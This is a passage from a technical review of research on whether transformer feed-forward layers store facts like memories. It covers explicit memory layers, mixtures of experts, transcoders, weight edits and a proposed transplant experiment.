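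The looped model and the 36-layer model use roughly the same computation but have different strengths. The looped model was better in all seven areas of mathematics. The 36-layer model predicted the answers better on five of the six common-sense tests for which the paper gives bits per byte. The exception was QASPER, which asks about the text of research papers. A difference in general quality alone could not produce this pattern, which suggests that mathematics benefits more from repeated computation, and common sense more from having many distinct weights.

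The 36-layer model has extra weights in attention as well as in feed-forward layers, so the crossover does not show where the knowledge is stored. The models with wider feed-forward layers give better evidence. Widening these layers improved the common-sense figure by about 4 percent at both depths, and the mathematics figure by only 2 to 3 percent. In this experiment, ordinary feed-forward layers behaved more like a store of knowledge than the memory banks did. The evidence is weak, though, because the models are small and accuracy fell in the wider 12-layer model.

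### More experts or more computation

Nakamura and colleagues found a crossover in mixtures of experts, where all the added parameters are in feed-forward layers. They trained 16-layer models with 8 to 256 experts per layer and had each token use 2 to 16 of them. They trained every model on 125 billion tokens, including 32 billion of mathematics.

As the number of experts grew, the training loss kept falling, and scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag kept rising. Scores on GSM8K and GSM-Plus, two sets of school mathematics problems, rose at first and then fell. Among models that did the same large amount of computation per token, those with more experts were better on TriviaQA and worse at mathematics. Jelassi and colleagues had found only that extra experts helped mathematics less than they helped recall.

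Letting each token use more experts had a different effect. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token solved more mathematics problems, while TriviaQA scores depended on the loss and hardly changed with the number of experts per token. Neither reinforcement learning on GSM8K nor taking the most common of 128 answers removed the disadvantage of the models with the most experts. Results on programming tests were similar.

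This is good evidence that recall and mathematics need different things from the feed-forward parameters, but it doesn't show that extra experts cannot reason. Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 training tokens per parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for this amount of text. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that with more parameters than this, each expert is trained on too little text to learn general methods, though it can still store facts. They accept that with more text the best number of experts for reasoning might be higher. They also did not try putting the extra parameters into attention, which might have helped recall just as much.

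### Fetching parameters by topic

Pouransari and colleagues at Apple store knowledge in blocks of feed-forward neurons and give the model only the blocks relevant to a question. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents by topic into 16 clusters, divided each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this to make four levels. Each cluster can have its own block. A separate text-embedding model turns the question into a vector, which is used to select one cluster at each level, and the neurons in those clusters' blocks are added to the model's own feed-forward layers. A model with 160 million parameters fetches about 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion, which adds 336 neurons to the 2,048 in each layer.

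To check whether choosing the right block matters, they also trained a generic block of the same size and used it for every question. The scores are averages within each of the two groups of tests.

| Base model | Common knowledge, generic block | Common knowledge, fetched blocks | Specific knowledge, generic block | Specific knowledge, fetched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 47.9 | 48.7 | 35.7 | 40.3 |
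| 410M | 55.5 | 56.1 | 41.8 | 45.9 |
| 1.4B | 64.4 | 64.5 | 51.3 | 54.9 |

Fetching the right blocks improved the specific-knowledge scores by about 4 points and hardly changed the others, with the same number of parameters in use. This result alone is a one-way separation, because it doesn't show that the other scores can change without affecting specific knowledge.

Another of their comparisons gave the 160M model a much larger set of fetched blocks, 238 million parameters, so that it used about as many parameters per question as their ordinary 410M model. The model with fetched blocks did better on specific knowledge (44.6 against 41.1) but worse on common knowledge (49.2 against 53.2) than the longest-trained version of the ordinary model. The specific-knowledge tests can't just be more sensitive, because then the same model would have won on both.

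But the tests of common knowledge mostly measure reading and pronoun resolution, and none requires a long chain of reasoning. The crossover therefore separates specialised knowledge from general language understanding, rather than recall from reasoning.

The benefit was largest for rare facts. The researchers asked for the atomic numbers of all 118 elements and grouped them by how often their names appear in the training text. For the rarest fifth, the 1.4B model answered 17 percent correctly without memory and 83 percent with it (about 4 and 20 of 24 elements). The model with memory had also trained on twice as many tokens, so memory may not account for the whole difference. In the 410M model, blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the bank lowered accuracy over all elements from 70 to 20 percent. This shows the model depends on those particular blocks, though comparing this with blocking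 a randomly chosen sixteenth would have made the result stronger.

When Pouransari and colleagues added memory to already trained models and trained only the memory, accuracy on atomic numbers rose from 1.7 to 49.2 percent in Gemma 3 270M and from 53.4 to 90.4 percent in Qwen 2.5 0.5B. It stayed at 96.6 percent in Llama 3.2 1B, which already answered almost all the questions correctly without the added memory.

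They also compared several forms of memory with equal numbers of fetched parameters. Extra feed-forward neurons did better than LoRA matrices at every size, and better than trainable keys and values read by attention. Among the LoRA versions, those that changed the feed-forward layers usually did best. This supports the claim that the feed-forward form is well suited to storing knowledge. But the keys and values were at a disadvantage because the model looked them up separately from the context. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found in 2019 that persistent vectors worked better when they shared one softmax with the context.

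### Gains and losses on scientific tasks

In most of these experiments, memory helps some tasks and leaves the others about the same. Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, found that it can also make performance worse. They added Engram-style memory to two already trained models and trained the memory on biology and chemistry tasks. In the biology tasks, the model has to answer factual questions about laboratory protocols, put their steps in order or detect errors in them. In the chemistry tasks, it has to analyse molecules, edit them or improve one of their properties. The table gives the percentage of correct or successful answers.

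| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | With memory | Qwen3-8B | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about protocols | 46 | 53 | 60 | 60 |
| Putting steps in order | 22 | 22 | 39 | 43 |
| Detecting errors | 56 | 56 | 60 | 61 |
| Editing molecules | 27 | 31 | 43 | 43 |
| Improving molecules | 23 | 31 | 13 | 19 |
| Understanding molecules | 63 | 56 | 52 | 53 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, memory improved answers to factual questions about protocols by 7 points and had no effect on ordering their steps, as we would expect if feed-forward layers work as memory. In Qwen3-8B, the same kind of memory, trained on the same kind of data, improved the ordering by 4 points but had no effect on the factual questions.

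The largest loss came from combining memory with LoRA, which lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the protocol questions from 60 percent with LoRA alone to 39 percent. Some of the gains may have little to do with chemistry. When asked to improve a molecule, Qwen2.5-7B gave a readable final molecule 98 percent of the time with memory, up from 89 percent without it. This accounts for a small part of its higher success rate. LoRA alone raised the same model's score for editing molecules from 27 to 48 percent, much more than memory did.

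Bi and colleagues also grouped questions by how the original model had failed. On questions where its answers varied between attempts, memory raised scores by about 2 points in biology and lowered them by about 4 in chemistry. On chemistry questions where its reasoning had contained errors, memory raised scores by 4.7 points. Part of that gain could be chance, because when a model samples its answers, it often does better on a second try at questions it failed. Bi and colleagues conclude that models should use such a memory selectively. A rule that switched memory on based on features of the question did better than switching it on equally often at random.

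### Why memory sometimes helps reasoning

At least three explanations could account for gains on reasoning tasks. A lookup may free early layers from recognising names and phrases, which leaves more depth for reasoning. It may supply facts that the reasoning problem requires. Or it may lower the model's loss in general, which tends to improve every ability. These explanations predict different results:

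| Experiment | Freed depth | Missing facts | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put every necessary fact in the prompt | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Gain remains |
| Compare models with equal loss | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain disappears |
| Move the memory to late layers | Gain shrinks | Gain remains if the facts still arrive in time | Gain follows the loss |

Lower loss alone is a poor explanation for gains in mathematics. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, models with equal loss differed in mathematical ability, and some with lower loss were worse at mathematics. Cheng and colleagues also compared models with equal loss on long texts, and the Engram model still performed clearly better. They did not repeat this equal-loss comparison on BIG-Bench Hard, where the memory's gain was largest, so lower loss may still account for some of that gain.

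Better factual recall alone can produce large gains on questions that need several steps. Suppose a model knows each fact with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and always combines them correctly. It answers 50 percent of one-fact questions and 25 percent of two-fact questions. If a memory raises the probability to 0.6, the scores become 60 and 36 percent. The two-fact score rises by 11 points and the one-fact score by 10, though the model reasons no better. This could explain much of the gain on HotpotQA, but not gains on tasks that supply the necessary information. Cheng and colleagues report that Engram gained 3.3 points on DROP, which supplies a paragraph with each question.

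Freed depth could explain such gains, but the direct evidence is limited. A 23-layer model using *Lngram*'s learned addresses did better than a mixture of experts with slightly more total and active parameters. In the main comparison, with about equal total parameters, the gains were statistically significant on HellaSwag, MMLU, SciQ and PIQA, but not on Winogrande. These results show that memory can be a better use of parameters, but none of the tests requires many successive steps of reasoning, where extra depth should matter most.

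In other designs, late memory works at least as well as early memory. In Frey and colleagues' models, the layers repeated most often were mainly later ones, which also tended to use the memory banks most. When Pouransari and colleagues put all the fetched neurons into the last ten layers of the 160M model, its specific-knowledge score rose by 2.7 points, compared with 0.8 points when they used the first ten. Its common-knowledge score rose by a point with late memory and not at all with early memory. However, the rest of that model was frozen, so its later layers could not learn to use any depth that early memory might have freed.

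## From explicit memories back to ordinary feed-forward layers

Researchers put explicit memories into transformers on purpose, whereas the memory account is about transformers that nobody designed to have one. Getting from the first kind of model to the second takes an argument with three premises:

1. A transformer with an explicit memory in place of its feed-forward layers performs as well as an ordinary one.
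2. In that transformer, the memory stores facts.
3. The memory does the job that the feed-forward layers would have done.

If all three hold, ordinary feed-forward layers store facts too, and in that sense they are memories.

The best evidence for equal performance is still from 2019, when Sukhbaatar and colleagues matched ordinary transformers with small merged models of the same size that had no feed-forward layers. But Ndubuaku and colleagues nearly matched an ordinary transformer of equal size with attention alone, so equal performance does not require fixed slots. The designs that clearly improve factual recall keep most of their feed-forward layers, and Memory+ got worse when its memories replaced six of them instead of three. MemoryLLM, which turned every feed-forward layer into a table, predicted text worse than an ordinary transformer of the same size.

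There is better evidence for the premise about stored facts. Cai and colleagues wrote thousands of facts into the rows of a token-addressed memory and removed individual facts by undoing individual updates. But the researchers had added those facts themselves. For facts learned in pretraining, Cheng and colleagues switched off a whole memory, which shows that the model needs the memory for those facts, but not that the memory stores them.

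### A table in place of a calculator

The premise about the memory's job is the weakest of the three. Suppose an office replaces its calculator with a printed multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12. The table stores its answers, and for small numbers they match the calculator's, but this doesn't show that the calculator had a table inside it.

The office can still multiply larger numbers. To find 23 × 4, the staff look up 2 × 4 and 3 × 4, turn the 8 into 80 and add 12. The office performs as well as before, but the staff now do part of what the calculator used to do. A transformer trained from scratch with a memory can adjust in the same way, because training adapts attention and the remaining feed-forward layers to what the memory supplies. The Engram model seems to have done this, since it recognised names in earlier layers than the comparison model did.

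The premise still has some support. A memory layer receives its input and adds its output at the same points as the layer it replaces, and it is trained on the same text. If attention is bad at supplying facts that are missing from the context, training should push the layer next to it to supply them, whether that layer is a memory or an ordinary feed-forward layer.

Ordinary transformers differ in how much they rely on attention or feed-forward layers to recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) describes tests that blocked the output of attention or feed-forward layers in several families of models. In the Qwen-based models, factual recall depended mostly on early attention layers, for reasons that remain unclear. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) had already shown that attention can memorise associations without feed-forward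 layers. So we can't assume that a feed-forward layer would have stored facts just because the explicit memory layer that replaced it does.

### When the memory does better than the layer

Better recall after a replacement can also be used to argue against the view that feed-forward layers work as memory. If a lookup recalls facts better than the feed-forward layer it replaced, then the ordinary layer is either a poor memory or something more than a memory. Defenders of the view can reply that even a poor memory counts as a memory.

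The reply is fair, but it means the comparison no longer tests whether feed-forward layers work as memory. If equal recall shows that they are memories, and better recall by the replacement shows that they are poor memories, then no score on a factual benchmark could count against the memory account.

Whether feed-forward layers are "poor" memories also depends on whether the comparison holds computation or parameters fixed. Memory layers recall more for the same computation, but the dense models of Berges and colleagues recalled more per parameter, although they may have stored some of the facts in attention.

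Feed-forward layers may do more than store information, and a memory layer that performs better in their place can't rule this out. To find out what feed-forward layers do, researchers have to study them in ordinary models.

### Replacing a layer after training

The most direct way to keep a network from dividing its work differently among its layers is to train it, freeze it and then replace the feed-forward layer, because attention remains fitted to the original layer's output.

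Interpretability researchers do this with transcoders. A transcoder is a second network that learns to reproduce the output of one trained feed-forward layer from the same input. It has many more slots than the layer but activates only a few at a time, which makes it a selective key-value lookup. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) measures how faithful the copy is by putting it in place of the original layer and checking how much the model's loss rises. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) reports that replacing one feed-forward layer this way in Pythia 160M, a small open model, raised the loss to about that of a version trained on only a quarter of the data.

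Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced every feed-forward layer at once. Their cross-layer transcoder lets a slot read the hidden state at one layer and add a different value at each later one. In the notation used so far, its copy of the output of layer ℓ is

$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} f\big(x^{(\ell')}K_{\ell'}^{\top}\big)\,V_{\ell' \to \ell},$$

where f sets every match below a trained threshold to zero. The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million slots, of which about 88 were active for a typical token. Its outputs differed from the original layers' by a normalised error of about 11.5 percent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, a version with 30 million slots had an error of 21.7 percent.

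With all its feed-forward layers replaced, the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as before on 50 percent of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text. Still, the replacement layers are far from a working substitute. The feed-forward layers may do something a sparse lookup can't, or small errors may just add up from layer to layer in a network that wasn't trained to tolerate them.

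High fidelity would not settle the matter either, because a single layer is often easy to replace. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced trained feed-forward layers, one at a time, with the best-fitting linear map, a single matrix plus a constant vector. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 2 to 15 raised perplexity by only 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Replacing the last layer raised it by 12.3 percent, and replacing the first raised it catastrophically. In GPT-2 Large, no replacement raised perplexity by more than 3.7 percent. The Pythia models were more sensitive to replacement, and replacing the first layer of the largest one raised its perplexity sixfold.

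A linear map cannot switch slots off, so it cannot be a selective lookup. In GPT-2 Medium it also has about an eighth of the parameters of the layer it replaces. If the middle layers store many separate facts, removing the other seven eighths of the parameters should erase most of them, yet perplexity hardly changes. Either those layers store little, or a 2 percent rise in perplexity can hide the loss of many rare facts. A replacement study therefore needs a linear map as a control and a direct test of factual recall.

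Balogh's results also bear on token-addressed memories. Balogh listed the tokens that seemed to need the nonlinear layer most in one set of Wikipedia articles and checked whether the same tokens needed it elsewhere. The correlation was 0.04 in other Wikipedia articles and −0.06 in fiction. Whether a layer needed its nonlinearity at a given position depended on the context and hardly at all on the token, which is not what we would expect if these layers mainly looked tokens up.

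### The layer's own slots

A transcoder adds slots that the original layer didn't have. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept the layer's own neurons and let only the strongest few dozen act on each token. This did badly on its own, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found. But with one trained linear map added to correct the output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders, across several model families.

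The comparison slightly favours the neurons, because the linear map learned partly from the model's final predictions, and researchers don't normally train transcoders that way. It is still good evidence of selection. A few dozen of the 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B carry most of what the rest of the model uses. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, 58 to 83 percent of transcoder activity came from slots that closely copied a single neuron, so the transcoders had largely relearned slots that already existed.

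An explicit memory such as an Engram table gives a two-word phrase rows of its own, but an ordinary dense layer apparently spreads it over many neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 such phrases and looked for the slot that best detected each one. The chosen transcoder slots responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases. Neurons did so in 20.1 percent of cases in a mixture of experts, which has far more of them, and almost never in dense models.

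A selective slot may help with a computation, such as addition, instead of holding a fact. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one feed-forward layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder slots that matched these neurons. Removing those slots' contributions reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

Ameisen and colleagues show how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses slots of this type to add 36 and 59. Some slots respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and make answers ending in 5 more likely. Others respond to the rough size of the two numbers and make answers near 92 more likely. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the slots for the final 6, the model answered 98 with high confidence, as if both numbers ended in 9.

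Ameisen and colleagues call the slots for pairs of digits lookup-table features, and they explain why a network would need them. A slot's match is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, so it has the same restriction that Huang and colleagues found in product keys. A slot that responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no single slot can detect "the sum is 5". The network has to detect particular pairs first and then combine them.

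Here the calculator does seem to contain a small table and a procedure for using it on larger numbers. The table is part of the calculation, so the word "lookup" does little to distinguish memory from calculation. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a more mathematical account of another model, GPT-J, which represents numbers as points on a helix. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum from the helices for the two numbers, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

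A transcoder is itself a lookup, so it can make a network seem to use lookup tables when it doesn't. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy network whose workings are known in advance. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but replaced a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step lookups, and the usual pressure to activate few slots favoured this replacement. Similarly, a multiplication table gives 56 for 7 × 8 in one step, however many steps a calculator takes.

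Ameisen and colleagues checked for this by changing slots and comparing the effects in the original model with those in a replacement corrected to give identical outputs. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object more generally that because a transcoder's formula differs from the original layer's, it is hard to tell which of the layer's weights correspond to anything found in the transcoder. They instead split up the original weights, and have so far done this in a small language model with four layers.

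### Freezing parts of the network

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, left parts of a small transformer at their random starting values and trained the rest, without replacing any layers. The memorisation task had 262,144 keys, each paired with a random number from 1 to 512. No rule connected a key to its number, so the model had to store every pair, at nine bits each. In the retrieval task, the pairs appeared in the prompt, and the model only had to find the right one.

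| What stays random | Pairs memorised | Bits stored per trained parameter | Pairs retrieved from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 2.98 | 100% |
| The feed-forward layers | 19% | 1.13 | 100% |
| The matrices for attention's queries and keys | 69% | 2.25 | 97% |
| The whole attention pattern, the same for every input | 67% | 2.18 | 11% |

Freezing the feed-forward layers halves the number of trainable parameters, which would reduce storage in any case. But if the remaining half had stored as many bits per parameter as the full model, it would have held about 50 percent of the pairs instead of 19. Trained feed-forward layers therefore seem especially good at this kind of storage.

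Of the models in the second and fourth rows, the one with random feed-forward layers was much better at retrieval, and the one with a random attention pattern was much better at memorising.

Attention also mattered for memorisation. The query and key matrices hold only 8 percent of the parameters, yet freezing them lowered memorisation by 31 points. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and feed-forward layers store knowledge together, with feed-forward layers storing the larger share.

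This is the clearest experimental support for the memory account from ordinary feed-forward layers, but it has two gaps. The models were trained with their frozen parts in place, so they too could divide the work in unusual ways. The crossover also separates memorising from finding things in the prompt, but not memorising from calculating. Dong and colleagues also tested addition, but their main results leave out the model with random feed-forward layers, the one that could have shown whether those layers are needed only for storage.

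### Editing the weights of a finished model

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) avoided the first of these gaps by working on an already trained model, OLMo-2 7B. They wanted to separate the weights used for many texts from those used for only a few.

Their method relies on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when weights change. Each memorised passage depends sharply on a different combination of weights, so the loss averaged over a lot of text looks flat along these combinations. It stays curved along the combinations that many texts share.

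To estimate the average curvature of a weight matrix, Merullo and colleagues collect the vectors that enter it and the error signals that come back to it in training. They find the main directions of each and pair every input direction with every error direction. Each pair corresponds to one component of the matrix, and the product of the two directions' strengths estimates that component's curvature. Suppose the error signals have two directions with strengths 8 and 2, and the inputs have two with strengths 9 and 1. The four components then have estimated curvatures of 72, 18, 8 and 2. Merullo and colleagues keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60 percent of the total, so in this example they would keep the first and delete the other three.

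They edited only the feed-forward layers in three of the model's 32 blocks. The table gives the range of scores within each group of tests, as a share of the model's scores before the edit.

| Type of task | Share of the original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without one | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
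| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The two groups of factual questions make a good comparison because TriviaQA appears in both, once with the relevant Wikipedia article and once without. The edited model could still answer questions from a text it was given, but it had lost some of its stored facts. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78 percent for naming the head of a company but hardly changed for naming a country's largest city.

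The rest of the network could not adapt to the edit, so ordinary feed-forward layers evidently contribute something to factual recall that matters much less for logical reasoning. But the edit doesn't show that logical reasoning is possible without these layers, because it kept their most widely used components and left the other 29 blocks unchanged. Some of the logic tests also have few possible answers, so guessing raises the scores on them.

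It is also unclear whether the edit deleted any facts. Merullo and colleagues changed the up-projection and the gate but not the down-projection. If feed-forward layers work as key-value memories, this damaged the keys and left every value intact. The facts may still have been stored but no longer retrievable.

The fall in arithmetic is harder to explain with a simple memory account. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised its arithmetic, or that exact calculation may need specialised weights that the model uses for few other texts. The second explanation would mean that the method separates common from rare uses of the weights rather than memory from computation. The slots that Ameisen and colleagues found for pairs of digits would fit either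 explanation.

Two further studies suggest that feed-forward layers do more than supply facts. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained to reason. The two models' most likely next tokens differed 39.2 percent of the time, and fine-tuning feed-forward layers reduced this to 8.5 percent. Those layers can therefore hold much of what reasoning training changes, although this does not show that the original training put it there.

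In *More Than Memory*, Yang (2026) scaled the output of one feed-forward layer at a time while the model retrieved an answer from a long text. If u is the hidden state before the layer and F is the layer's output, the next layer receives u + αF, with α between 0 and 2. Yang measured the right answer's margin over the best wrong one. In seven of eight combinations of model and task, removing the last feed-forward layer's output increased this margin, and doubling that output decreased it. Sixty percent of layers changed role between questions that repeated the text's wording and questions that paraphrased it.

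Yang argues that this is not how passive storage behaves, since removing a store should mainly remove useful information. But a stored fact can also be wrong in context. In a story where Peru has moved its capital to Cusco, a layer that retrieves "Lima" pushes the model away from the right answer, so removing the layer helps. The results therefore count against the idea that a feed-forward layer only adds helpful facts, but not against the idea that it stores them. Yang's practical advice holds either way. Anyone who replaces a feed-forward layer should check whether the new layer pushes the model in the same direction as the old one, as well as whether it retrieves the right entry.

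### An experiment for the missing premise

Testing the premise about what the memory does requires following the same facts in an ordinary transformer and in one with a memory layer. None of these studies does this, but an experiment could by moving weights between copies of a model.

Researchers would train an ordinary transformer and a model with product-key memories in place of some of its feed-forward layers, using the same text and equal total parameters. Near the end of training, they would make two copies of each model and teach the copies conflicting facts about the same invented people. For example, copy A would be taught that a person was born in Oslo, and copy B that the same person was born in Quito. They would then move the memories from copy B into copy A, or the feed-forward layers at the same depths in the ordinary model, and ask copy A where the person was born.

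*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes a similar transplant. A small transformer learns one set of sequences, then forgets it while learning another. A hybrid model then combines the later attention weights with the earlier feed-forward weights. If the feed-forward layer holds the associations, the hybrid should recall the first set better than chance. In another transplant, from *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, answers matched the swapped-in feed-forward layer more than 99 percent of the time, but only in a transformer modified to make this possible.

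The results for the two models would have to be read together:

| Ordinary model after the transplant | Memory model after the transplant | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "Quito" | Answers "Quito" | The memory took over storage from the layers it replaced |
| Answers "Oslo" | Answers "Quito" | The memory stores facts that an ordinary model keeps elsewhere |
| Gives neither answer | Answers "Quito" | The ordinary model stores the fact across several parts, and the memory brings it together in one place |
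| Any answer | Answers "Oslo" | The memory doesn't store the fact, so the argument fails at its second premise |

The second row would refute the premise even if the two models scored identically on every benchmark. The third would fit what Dong and colleagues found. To interpret that result, the researchers would have to check that the hybrid still predicted other text normally, since a model broken by the transplant would also give neither answer. Moving the attention weights in a separate run would show whether they carry the fact by themselves.

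Even the first row would not show that storage is all the ordinary layers do. To test this, the researchers could freeze the ordinary model and train a sparse lookup to copy its feed-forward layers, using text that omits half the invented facts and half of all two-digit sums. If the model with the copied layers lost the omitted facts but could still do the omitted sums, the layers would be storing facts one by one and calculating sums by some general method. If it lost both, either the layers would also store arithmetic case by case, or the lookup would be too crude a copy to learn the method. A small ordinary feed-forward layer trained on the same text could distinguish these explanations, because it would recover the sums only if there were a method to learn. If the omitted facts survived, they must have come from elsewhere in the network. A linear map trained in the same way would show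 how much the model can do with hardly any storage in those layers.

For the transplant to work, the two copies have to stay similar enough for their weights to fit together, so they can't train separately for long. The experiment would therefore test facts learned late in training, which a transformer may store in a different place from facts it has seen since the beginning.
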